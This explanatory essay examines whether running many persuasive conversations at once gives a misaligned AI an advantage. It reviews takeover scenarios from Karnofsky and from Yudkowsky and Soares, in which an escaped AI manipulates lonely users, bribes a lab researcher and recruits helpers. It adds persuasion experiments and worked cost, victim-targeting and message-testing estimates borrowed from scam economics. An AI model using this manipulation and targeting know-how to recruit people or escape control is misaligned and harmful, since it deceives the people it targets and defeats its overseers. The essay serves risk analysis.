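# Many personalized conversations at once as an AI's advantage in manipulation

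## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry that an AI system could gain power by talking to people. According to the argument from parallel conversations, it could do this by talking to, say, a million different people at once, even if it were no more persuasive than a good salesperson or campaign volunteer. If this is right, an AI could be dangerous without being better at persuasion than any human who ever lived.

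The argument concerns a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It would run on other people's computers, and the owners could switch it off. It would need money to rent its own hardware, people to do physical work, and access to restricted systems and buildings. Humans can supply all of these. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) remark in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI lacks hands, but people have them and will work for pay.

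Parallelism here means running many conversations at the same time, each handled by its own copy of a model. It differs from throughput, which is how fast a persuader delivers text or information within one conversation. For example, a person who talks fast has high throughput but still talks to one person at a time.

### From skill to numbers

The best-known early treatment, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), attributes an AI's advantage in manipulation to skill. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. He reserves the word "superpower" for abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an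 AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants.

The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer and us to a human and a mouse; Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a closer comparison. Anyone who shares this doubt has a reason to reject the idea of an exceptionally persuasive AI. The doubt has much less force against the idea of a great many persuaders of ordinary ability, because ordinary persuaders succeed some of the time.

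*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* retells an older story of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and then needs at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into helping. The plan depends mostly on biochemistry and hardly on persuasion. Still, the AI has to find that one person among billions, and if it could sound out thousands of candidates at once, it would not have to be good at fooling any particular one of them.

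Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, shifts the argument from skill to time. Barnes starts out skeptical, having found no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. Only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the measurable effects of propaganda that she could find were only about one or two percentage points of vote share. She also expects evolution to have made people hard to manipulate in short exchanges with strangers they have no reason to trust.

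But the exposure in those studies was also small, often a few minutes of television a week. Friends and partners, who spend hours with a person, probably have far more influence, though Barnes concedes that good data are scarce. She concludes that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". If so, an AI with no superhuman skill could have a large effect just by spending hours talking with each person.

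Barnes's main example is an AI companion with a persona (a name, a history and a manner) made for one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. She counts the technology as working if, after some months, there is about an even chance that the person has formed an emotional bond with it, and if it sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. She gave a 30 percent chance that this would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 15 percent chance for an AI that could win lasting trust from someone already warned that it might be lying. She called these numbers "very made-up". Her chief worry was that ideologies would harden and spread across society, a threat she judged perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios of AI misalignment. The argument from parallelism uses her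 point about hours for a different purpose.

The numbers come from Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky set superintelligence aside and asked what AIs of roughly human ability could do. He argued that because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run a great many copies. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive, he estimated several hundred million copies running for about a year each, or roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. In an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman drew the underlying distinction between software, which can be copied freely, and hardware, which costs money for every unit. The number of AI persuaders therefore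 depends on the supply of chips.

Persuasion plays only a supporting part in Karnofsky's case. His AIs need property and servers that nobody will shut down, and human allies could rent these for them. The AIs might recruit such allies through manipulation, deception, threats, or honest promises of better treatment later. Most of the copies could be doing other things, such as earning money, breaking into computers or designing weapons, and the whole case assumes that they coordinate with one another. Karnofsky repeated the case in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, where he said that one could make the entire case for extreme concern assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. Wiblin, the host, thought it a shame that people had so rarely made this "sheer numbers argument". The argument also has fewer independent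 sources than it seems to, since Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussion of his post and Barnes also built on Shulman's ideas.

In 2023, a blogger used a series of Twitter polls to test which parts of a thought experiment people doubted. The AI in it is smarter and faster than humans and can copy itself, but it may not improve itself, invent new technology or use anything like mind control. It follows a "non-brilliant" plan in ten steps. It gets money, gets people to do things for pay or for other reasons, prevents rival AIs from being created, accumulates power, puts its own people in control, and finally automates the infrastructure and kills everyone. Respondents mostly granted that the AI could make money and find people to work for it, but nearly half thought it would fail to stop its rivals. About a third considered the AI the favorite to complete the whole plan, and about half did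 not. The respondents were one writer's followers, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public. The polls are more useful for showing which steps respondents doubted most. They found it easier to believe that the AI could hire people than that it could use them to gain lasting control.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the fullest story of parallel persuasion. Their fictional AI, Sable, runs on 200,000 chips at once, and they liken it to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. After Sable escapes, its developer releases a smaller version to the public, and Sable can now keep a small file on every human being and decide how to manipulate each one. It befriends its loneliest users and notes which Washington lobbyists seem easiest to influence. To get access to a biological laboratory, it tries a dozen plans in parallel,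 including finding a jaded researcher who will take bribes for after-hours work; many of the plans fail and a few succeed.

If the copies shared what they learned, they would have an advantage over a crowd of separate manipulators, because a line that worked on one person would at once be available for use on everyone else. Current language models do not have this ability built in. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that Sable runs as many separate copies in the video version, partly to bring it closer to today's systems. The book's story is itself an illustration. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, explains that the book deliberately uses an especially slow and comprehensible scenario and aims to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

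### The five premises

Put together, these sources give an argument with five premises:

1. Two-way conversation moves people more than broadcast messages do.
2. Human persuaders have only so many hours, and this has limited the supply of such conversation.
3. AI removes that limit.
4. Each conversation can have its own content and its own persona.
5. The AI can turn the agreement it wins into money, helpers and access.

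Premise 1 compares persuasive effects, which are shifts in attitude or behavior relative to a control group, usually measured in percentage points. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* reports that conversations with AI shifted attitudes more than video advertisements typically do in survey experiments. That supports the premise for short exchanges. But Barnes's comparison was with friends and spouses, and a single chat cannot show whether an AI that stays in touch for months would have anything close to their influence. The premise does not require an AI to be more persuasive than skilled humans within one conversation.

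How true premise 2 is depends on how long the conversations last, since the shortage of human hours is mild for a short pitch but severe for anything like a relationship. Barnes assumed a wage of $20 an hour when estimating the cost of hiring people to chat with an AI. At that wage, a million ten-minute conversations would cost about $3.3 million and occupy about 80 people for a year, which a large political campaign could afford. Giving a million people an hour of attention every day would take 125,000 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off.

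Premise 3 holds only to the extent that the AI has hardware to run on. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies assumes access to the computers that trained the model, which an escaped AI would not have. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by having the hidden copy of Sable run on only 2,000 chips, while its conversations with the public run on machines that its developer and customers pay for.

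Premise 4 combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. Personalization, or fitting a message's content to what is known about its recipient, might add little; King's College London reports that strategies without it worked about as well. A separate persona for each person could still be useful, for instance because two targets who talked to each other would not discover that the same persona had befriended them both.

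The argument depends most on premise 5, because a person who has come to agree with an AI has not yet acted for it, for example by paying for something or opening a door. Yudkowsky and Soares give the real example of Truth_Terminal, a chatbot account on X that asked for financial independence and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. This shows that an AI can get money by asking. But the account was posting to an audience, and one rich donor responded, so the case is closer to broadcasting than to a million private conversations.

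All five premises may also rest on the wrong picture of persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects the image of a salesman working on a reluctant customer. According to the post, people will usually be right to trust what the AI tells them, and the danger is that they won't notice when some of its advice is bad. Such an AI doesn't need to approach strangers, because its users come to it. But it does have to be a product that many people already use, as Sable's smaller version is.

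### A strong claim and a modest one

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The stronger one is that talk alone could bring an AI decisive power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* defends a version of this claim, in which an AI picks a portfolio of human proxies, helps each of them toward control of a country, and gives more help to those who make progress. It argues that an AI could do this because Lenin and Bonaparte did. The post responds to a friend's objection that there is mostly an efficient market for power, and that people adapt to a new trick in a way that software does not. It grants that most people with such ambitions fail, but relies on the portfolio to absorb the failures. That works if the failures stay separate, but less well if a target, a platform or an AI provider notices and reports one proxy and people start looking for the rest. In the post's second route,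 the AI wins over the head of an AI company, which requires an exceptional persuader in one conversation rather than many conversations at once.

The modest claim is that holding many conversations at once gives a misaligned AI a real advantage over human groups at some of the steps toward money, helpers and access. The five premises, if true, are enough to establish this. The strong claim requires two more things, that every later step keeps pace with the conversations and that opponents react too slowly.

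For example, a woman who wants to clean up her local park writes to 1,000 neighbors. A hundred answer, 40 promise to come, and 20 turn up. Answering, promising and turning up are conversion steps, stages at which some people drop out and the rest move on. The share who answer, here 10 percent, is the response rate. The woman owns only eight rakes, so if she writes to 10,000 people and the same shares hold, 200 turn up but still only eight can rake. Raking is the bottleneck, the step that limits the final result however much the other steps improve.

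Parallelism lets an AI contact more people. That may be most of what it needs when the goal is small sums from many people, or any one willing helper out of thousands, even if very few respond. It helps less when the AI needs an insider, a person with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or decisions. If only five people can approve a particular transfer or unlock a particular server, the AI has to win over one of them, and a million conversations with other people help only if they bring it closer to one of those five.

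## Is AI better than people within a single conversation?

The claim that AI is persuasive conflates three quantities: skill per word, which is how far a given amount of text moves its reader; throughput, which is the speed of delivery within a conversation; and the number of conversations. For example, three people might campaign to save a town library. Ann wins over a neighbor with one well-chosen sentence. Ben knows the council's budget by heart and gives his neighbor thirty facts in a few minutes. Carla has a mediocre pitch but knocks on every door in town.

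The argument from parallel conversations is mostly about how many people an AI can talk to at once. An experiment that compares one AI conversation with one human conversation doesn't test that advantage, and it measures skill and throughput together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

### The early studies: a tie

Until 2025, researchers who compared AI with human persuaders mostly found them about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations of individual scores in AI's favor (Hedges' g), with a confidence interval from about -0.05 to 0.09.

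About three quarters of the variation around this average reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, usually under 200 words. In that format an AI cannot write more than its human rival, so the comparison measures almost nothing but skill per word. AI seemed to do better in interactive conversations after adjustment for model and topic, but twelve results are too few to support such an analysis, according to the paper.

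In some tests of single messages, AI did better than most people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), written for the research group Forethought, cites a test in which OpenAI had contractors rate arguments like those on a Reddit debating forum. GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of the human ones. However, a high rating doesn't mean that an argument changed the contractor's mind.

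### AI against debaters and canvassers

In June 2026, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported a much harder test, comparing AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. The team included researchers from Oxford and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive in all four, the first three of which dealt with attitudes and the fourth with donations to charity.

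Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each one rated a stance on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human, and rated the stance again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and six turns.

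Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Researchers call this an active control. It takes up time and attention like a persuasive conversation but involves no attempt to persuade, so subtracting its effect removes any change caused just by chatting and answering the same question twice. All shifts reported here are relative to that control.

The researchers sought out persuasive people and gave them financial incentives to try hard. They began with ordinary crowd workers, then held a four-round tournament over three weeks among 1,154 others and invited back roughly the top tenth. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy stances to use, choosing those they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers came from a British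 fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In every group except the ordinary crowd workers, the best performer won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI, which averaged more than £8.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
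|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | £12, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

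Talking to an AI shifted people's ratings by about 12.9 points. Someone who would otherwise have rated a stance at 40 would end up near 53, compared with near 48 after talking to an elite debater.

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and practiced against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how the researchers had prompted it, how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their improvement of about one point could easily have been chance. AI's lead over them, measured within each study, went from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the studies.)

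Averages could still hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers estimated the effect of each crowd worker and debater separately. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, while AI in the same experiments scored 13.9. The method pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, which is sensible when most people held only ten or twenty conversations but makes an exceptional persuader hard to detect. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone would produce.

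AI led on all ten policy stances, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was largest with participants who started out disagreeing, possibly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. So the AI resembled Ben with his thirty facts, and it may have had no more of Ann's gift than the debaters did.

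To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI conversations to human length and speed. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and told the models to write about 51 words. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring the overall average back to about 51. For example, if the first half of the conversations had averaged 57 words, the target for the second half would be 45.

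The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Unrestricted AI beat the slowed version by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 5-point gap between an ordinary crowd worker and a coached debater.

AI's whole lead over the best-prepared humans, then, depended on volume, but its lead over other people may not depend on volume alone. The slowed AI still moved people about as much as the coached debaters did, and roughly twice as much as ordinary crowd workers did. If crowd workers write no slower than debaters, about half of AI's lead over them would remain after it was slowed. The argument from parallel conversations also requires much less of AI than tying with debaters who had picked their own topics, researched them for hours and studied their opponent.

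The experiment changed length and delay together, so it cannot show which of them matters more. A person can't type 294 words in under a second, so an AI posing as one would have to slow down and probably write less to be believable. It would lose some or all of its advantage in throughput, but based on these results it would still argue about as well as a coached debater.

### Why volume works

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words worked because they carried more information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by almost 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

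When the researchers compared groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their effects. They plotted the claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 brings the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Each further claim therefore adds less than the one before, so an AI that talked twice as much as today's would not be twice as persuasive.

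The link was weaker when the researchers counted only accurate claims. Hardly anyone can check 37 statements during a 14-minute chat, and a false one may persuade about as well as a true one if it sounds right. Someone who changes his mind in such a conversation may have learned something, or he may just have been unable to think of another reply.

Comparing groups in this way cannot prove that claims cause persuasion, because the groups also differed in other ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study in *Science*, provides better evidence because it varied the instructions given to the models. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and an instruction to supply lots of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11.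 The same kind of instruction cut GPT-4o's accuracy from roughly 80 percent to 60 percent. David Rand, who worked on the study, explained that a bot required to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies that they ended up making only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better. The debaters' claims were therefore more effective on average, perhaps because the debaters chose better ones or fitted them better to what the other person had said. Nothing in the experiments suggests that AI finds arguments that human experts miss.

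Part of AI's effect may also come from how people behave toward it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The experimenters told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

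This complicates the test with the slowed AI, because participants rated the slowed version as more humanlike. If some of them took it for a person and argued back harder, part of the 4.2 points came from that rather than from the missing words. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is probably not the main explanation, since other experiments suggest that the content of the arguments accounts for much of the persuasion. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes one in which AI's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

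### How long the shift lasts

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in their first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants the same questions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

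Other studies checked sooner and found that more of the effect had lasted. In the conspiracy experiments that Linch cites, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used conversations with GPT-4 to reduce belief by about 20 percent, and the reduction persisted two months later. A mistaken belief about a past event may be easier to correct permanently than an opinion on pensions, which new headlines can keep changing.

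How much the fading matters depends on the AI's goal. If it needs a payment or an unlocked door that same afternoon, it doesn't matter how much the effect fades over the next ten months. If it needs someone to stay loyal for a year, one conversation won't be enough, and it will have to talk to that person repeatedly. An AI with many copies could do this more easily than a human group could, but Hackenburg and colleagues list it as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

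### Conversation against advertising

Premise 1 is that two-way conversation moves people more than broadcast messages do. A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, bears on this more directly than the comparison with human persuaders, which does not settle it. In the study, AI models talked to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, each model arguing for one of the leading candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), describes three rounds of messages in which the AI stayed polite, stuck to evidence and tailored its arguments to the voter's stated preferences. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

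Waldron reports that in an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 election, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), voters who had opposed the AI's candidate shifted by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

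In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand, also a senior author of this study, called the American shift "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from ads. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of it remained a month later. Few participants changed how they planned to vote, and a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9 percent of Trump voters changed sides. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the conversation changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own. The smaller shifts in the United States might mean that firm opinions are harder to change, since most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump.

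The comparison with ads is also less favorable to conversation than it looks. The conversations had four times the effect of a television ad, but they lasted about six minutes and an ad usually lasts about thirty seconds, so they weren't obviously more persuasive per minute. Still, a campaign can't expect twelve times the effect from a six-minute ad, because viewers would leave. It is fairer to compare conversation with a written message on the same issue. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that the *Levers* study found conversation 41 to 52 percent more effective than a written message.

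So premise 1 holds per person reached, at least over short periods, but it may not hold per minute of that person's attention. An AI with plenty of hardware has little need to limit how long it talks, but the person has other things to do.

### What paid volunteers cannot show

In all these experiments, participants had already agreed to listen to the AI. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold the beliefs in question very strongly. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small influence outside the laboratory than to the experiments. His best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of the median person and the median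 professional, but his definition of persuasion extends well beyond arguing in a chat window and includes building relationships and capturing the attention of crowds.

The part of AI's lead that comes from writing more depends most on participants being paid to read. Participants who earn about £12 an hour have a reason to finish a 294-word reply, but someone waiting for a bus may skim it on their phone or close the app. The AI might then have to write shorter messages, and its advantage over a skilled human could shrink or disappear, much as it did when the researchers slowed it down.

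The rules of the experiment also held the humans back in ways real life would not. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for an answer. A fundraiser who could paste from a folder of prepared answers could send far more information than the debaters did. No group in the experiments had such a folder, so nobody knows how much it would reduce AI's lead.

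Everyone in the experiments also talked to strangers, in writing, about questions where changing their minds had no consequences for them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. For example, a stranger online might persuade a laboratory technician to copy some files for him. If she then mentions it to a colleague she has worked with for ten years, and the colleague thinks it sounds odd, that could change her mind without dozens of facts to support it.

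## What running many conversations at once adds

Carla, who went door to door to save the town library, could knock on only one door at a time. If a thousand copies of her went out together, the campaign would collect more signatures (volume) and have a better chance of finding the one retired lawyer in town who will fight the closure for free (search). It could cover the whole town before the council votes on Thursday (speed). If the copies compared notes, they might notice that people care more about the children's corner than the budget, and change their pitch (learning). And if a neighbor mentioned that a councillor's mother borrows large-print novels, the copy due to visit that councillor could bring it up (coordination).

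Only speed always requires the conversations to happen at the same time. Volume and search depend on the total number of conversations, so one persuader with years to spare would do as well as a thousand equally skilled ones with a week. Learning also depends on the total, but some conversations have to finish before others start so that the later ones can use the lessons. Coordination usually requires only shared notes, unless several people have to act at the same moment.

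### What a million conversations would cost

The median conversation in the policy experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) lasted 14 minutes. At that length, a million conversations would take one person about 233,000 hours, or roughly 117 working years at 2,000 hours a year. A typical canvasser in those experiments had held about 10,000 conversations, so a million is about 100 times as many.

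A firm with 117 employees could get through that in a year, for about $4.7 million in wages at Barnes's $20 an hour, or about £33 million at the canvassers' £140. Some criminals already have far more staff. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) mention gangs in Asia that kidnap or indenture thousands of people to run scams.

An AI could hold the million conversations far more cheaply. Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Six replies of 294 words, the typical length for the AI in the experiments, come to a little under 2,500 tokens, so a million conversations would take about 2.5 billion output tokens. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, so the output would cost about $1,250.

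Before each reply, the model processes its instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the customer pays for this input too. Suppose the instructions and the notes on the person take up 1,000 tokens, and the person writes about 50 tokens per turn. Over six turns, the model processes about 13,300 input tokens, five times as many as it generates. At $0.10 per million input tokens, this adds about $1,330 to the cost of the million conversations, or about $500 if the provider stores the earlier text and charges its discounted rate for reusing it.

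Without that discount, the total is about $2,600. On one of the strongest models available, at the $8 and $40 per million tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, it would be about $206,000, still less than a twentieth of the wages at $20 an hour. Phone calls would cost more. OpenAI's voice model costs 5 cents a minute, so 14 million minutes would come to $700,000, before any charge for the text model behind it. An AI running on stolen hardware wouldn't pay list prices, but they give a rough idea of how much computing power it would need.

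Nobody has tested GPT-6 Luna against canvassers, but a cheap model can still be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) raised the persuasive effect of an open model small enough to run on a good laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Long relationships require much more rereading, because the amount of text the model rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Over 60 turns, the model would read about 890,000 tokens, 67 times as many as over six turns. An AI that stayed in touch with someone for months would probably keep a short summary of earlier chats and read that instead, but it might then forget something the person expects it to remember.

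The people on the other end would have to spend 233,000 hours too, and running more copies of the AI doesn't reduce that. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, participants' time for a million conversations would cost £2.8 million, over a thousand times what GPT-6 Luna would cost to run. An AI that doesn't pay people to listen has to offer them something else, such as company or useful advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that limited attention has always held back large-scale persuasion and that AI does not obviously change this. They add that many platforms verify their users' identities, so an AI may not reach the people it targets.

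Russia's Internet Research Agency had a similar problem on Twitter in 2016. Its staff produced a great many posts, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of them, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*). Schroeder and colleagues blame this on human operators being expensive and slow, a constraint AI would ease. It is less clear that AI would have spread the posts to the other 99 percent, since that depended on whom people followed and what Twitter showed them.

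### How many have to run at the same time

The average number of conversations in progress equals the total number, times the length of each, divided by the period over which they are spread. For a million 14-minute conversations, this gives:

| Time to finish | Average number in progress | People needed, at one chat each |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 27 | 117 |
| One week | 1,400 | 5,800 |
| One day | 9,700 | 29,000 |
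| One hour | 233,000 | 233,000 |

The last column is based on people working eight hours a day and forty hours a week, and an AI working around the clock. Its estimate of how many people a text campaign would need is somewhat high, because one person can keep several slow chats open at once.

If the work can take a year, the AI's advantage over a human group is mostly that it is cheaper. If the work has to be done in a day, few human organizations could find 29,000 persuaders, let alone train them and keep them from talking about it. The AI would need to hold only about 10,000 conversations at a time on average, and more at busy hours, which is a tiny fraction of the several hundred million copies that Karnofsky estimated on Cold Takes. The hardware is also idle for most of each conversation, while the other person reads and types.

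Speed would matter most to an AI that expects someone to stop it, since it could finish before a platform or the police worked out what was happening. But it would still have to wait for people to reply, which may take days, and some kinds of trust take weeks to build however many copies of the AI are running. Help Net Security's *The long conversations that reveal how scammers work* describes a project in which UC San Diego researchers used a language model with synthetic personas, under human oversight, to talk to online scammers. In seven weeks they drew in 4,725 scammer accounts and held conversations with 568 of them. The longest conversation lasted 46 days and the average was 7.8 days, which means that about 90 were open at any one time. With more copies the team might have talked to more scammers, but each scammer would have taken just as long to reply.

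Extra copies also have a more modest advantage because nobody has to wait. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could run their experiments only in four-hour windows each day, when the human persuaders were logged in. Even then, participants assigned to a human found a partner less often, because a persuader had to be free. If someone writes back at three in the morning, an AI could answer before they lose interest.

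### From contacts to results

The result of a campaign of this kind is a product of five factors:

yield = people contacted × response rate × share who stay × share who agree × share who follow through

Suppose an AI writes to a million people to get them to put up a poster. With invented but not absurd numbers, 2 percent reply (20,000), half of those stay long enough to hear the request (10,000), a tenth of those agree (1,000), and a fifth of those who agree put up the poster (200). The AI could double the total to 400 by writing to another million people, or, without any extra conversations, by getting 40 percent of those who agree to follow through instead of 20 percent.

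Increasing the first factor helps only while there are new people to contact and the other four factors hold steady. If the posters have to go up in a city of 1.2 million, an AI that had contacted a million people there would have only 200,000 left, and would soon be going back to people who had already ignored it or said no.

The shares also tend to fall before the pool runs out, because a sensible persuader starts with the best prospects. Herley (2012) worked this out for online fraud in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*. In his model, an attacker scores everyone on observable traits, such as where they live or work. "Viable" people, meaning those who would be profitable to attack, tend to score higher than the rest.

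In one of Herley's examples, a tenth of the population is viable, and a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If a success brings in nine times what a failure costs, the attacker does best by approaching about the top-scoring quarter of the population. That quarter contains 82 percent of the viable people, so about one approach in three succeeds. Among the remaining three quarters, only about one person in 41 is viable. An attacker who picked people at random would not see this drop in his success rate, but he would succeed only about one time in ten from the start.

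Whether the poorer prospects are worth approaching depends on what a conversation costs. Let d be the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from a success and C the cost of a failure. Approaching everyone brings in dG − (1 − d)C per person on average, which is positive only if

d > C / (G + C)

Suppose a success is worth $100. At $20 an hour, a 14-minute conversation costs $4.67 in wages, so a human group breaks even if at least one person in 22 is viable. If an AI's conversations cost a quarter of a cent each, one in about 38,000 is enough. Most of the AI's advantage in finding viable people comes from this lower cost rather than from holding many conversations at once.

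The calculation covers only the talking and leaves out things such as the work of setting up accounts and the risk that someone reports the AI. It also assumes that the AI has nothing left to do once a person says yes. Herley notes that criminals can steal bank passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage people to move the money out.

His answer to the question in his title is that an absurd story about African riches saves labor. It puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer doesn't waste hours on people who will back out when asked to wire money. In the yield formula, the scammer accepts a low response rate to get higher shares at the later steps. Schneier and Raghavan argued in 2023 that the labor of persuasion, not the number of replies, limited such scams, and that language models would remove that limit. An AI that can talk to everyone who replies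 can open with a more believable story, which appeals to many more people.

When an AI needs only one person to agree, the benefit of contacting more people falls off quickly. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, asking 1,000 people gives a 63 percent chance of at least one yes, and asking 5,000 gives more than 99 percent. Going from 5,000 conversations to a million barely raises that chance, though it gives the AI more potential helpers to choose from.

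### Learning which approach works

An individual persuader sees too few cases to learn much about small differences. Suppose one opening line gets 10 percent of people to agree and another gets 11 percent. By a common statistical rule of thumb, telling them apart reliably takes about 15,000 conversations with each. A canvasser who has 10,000 conversations in a career has too few to do this. An AI with a million conversations could use 30,000 for the test and the better line in the other 970,000, for up to 9,700 more agreements.

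The test takes far more conversations when success is rare. If the two rates are 0.10 and 0.12 percent, it takes about 440,000 with each opening, or most of the million. An AI can therefore learn quickly how to get replies, but it may never have enough data to learn how to get something that hardly anyone agrees to.

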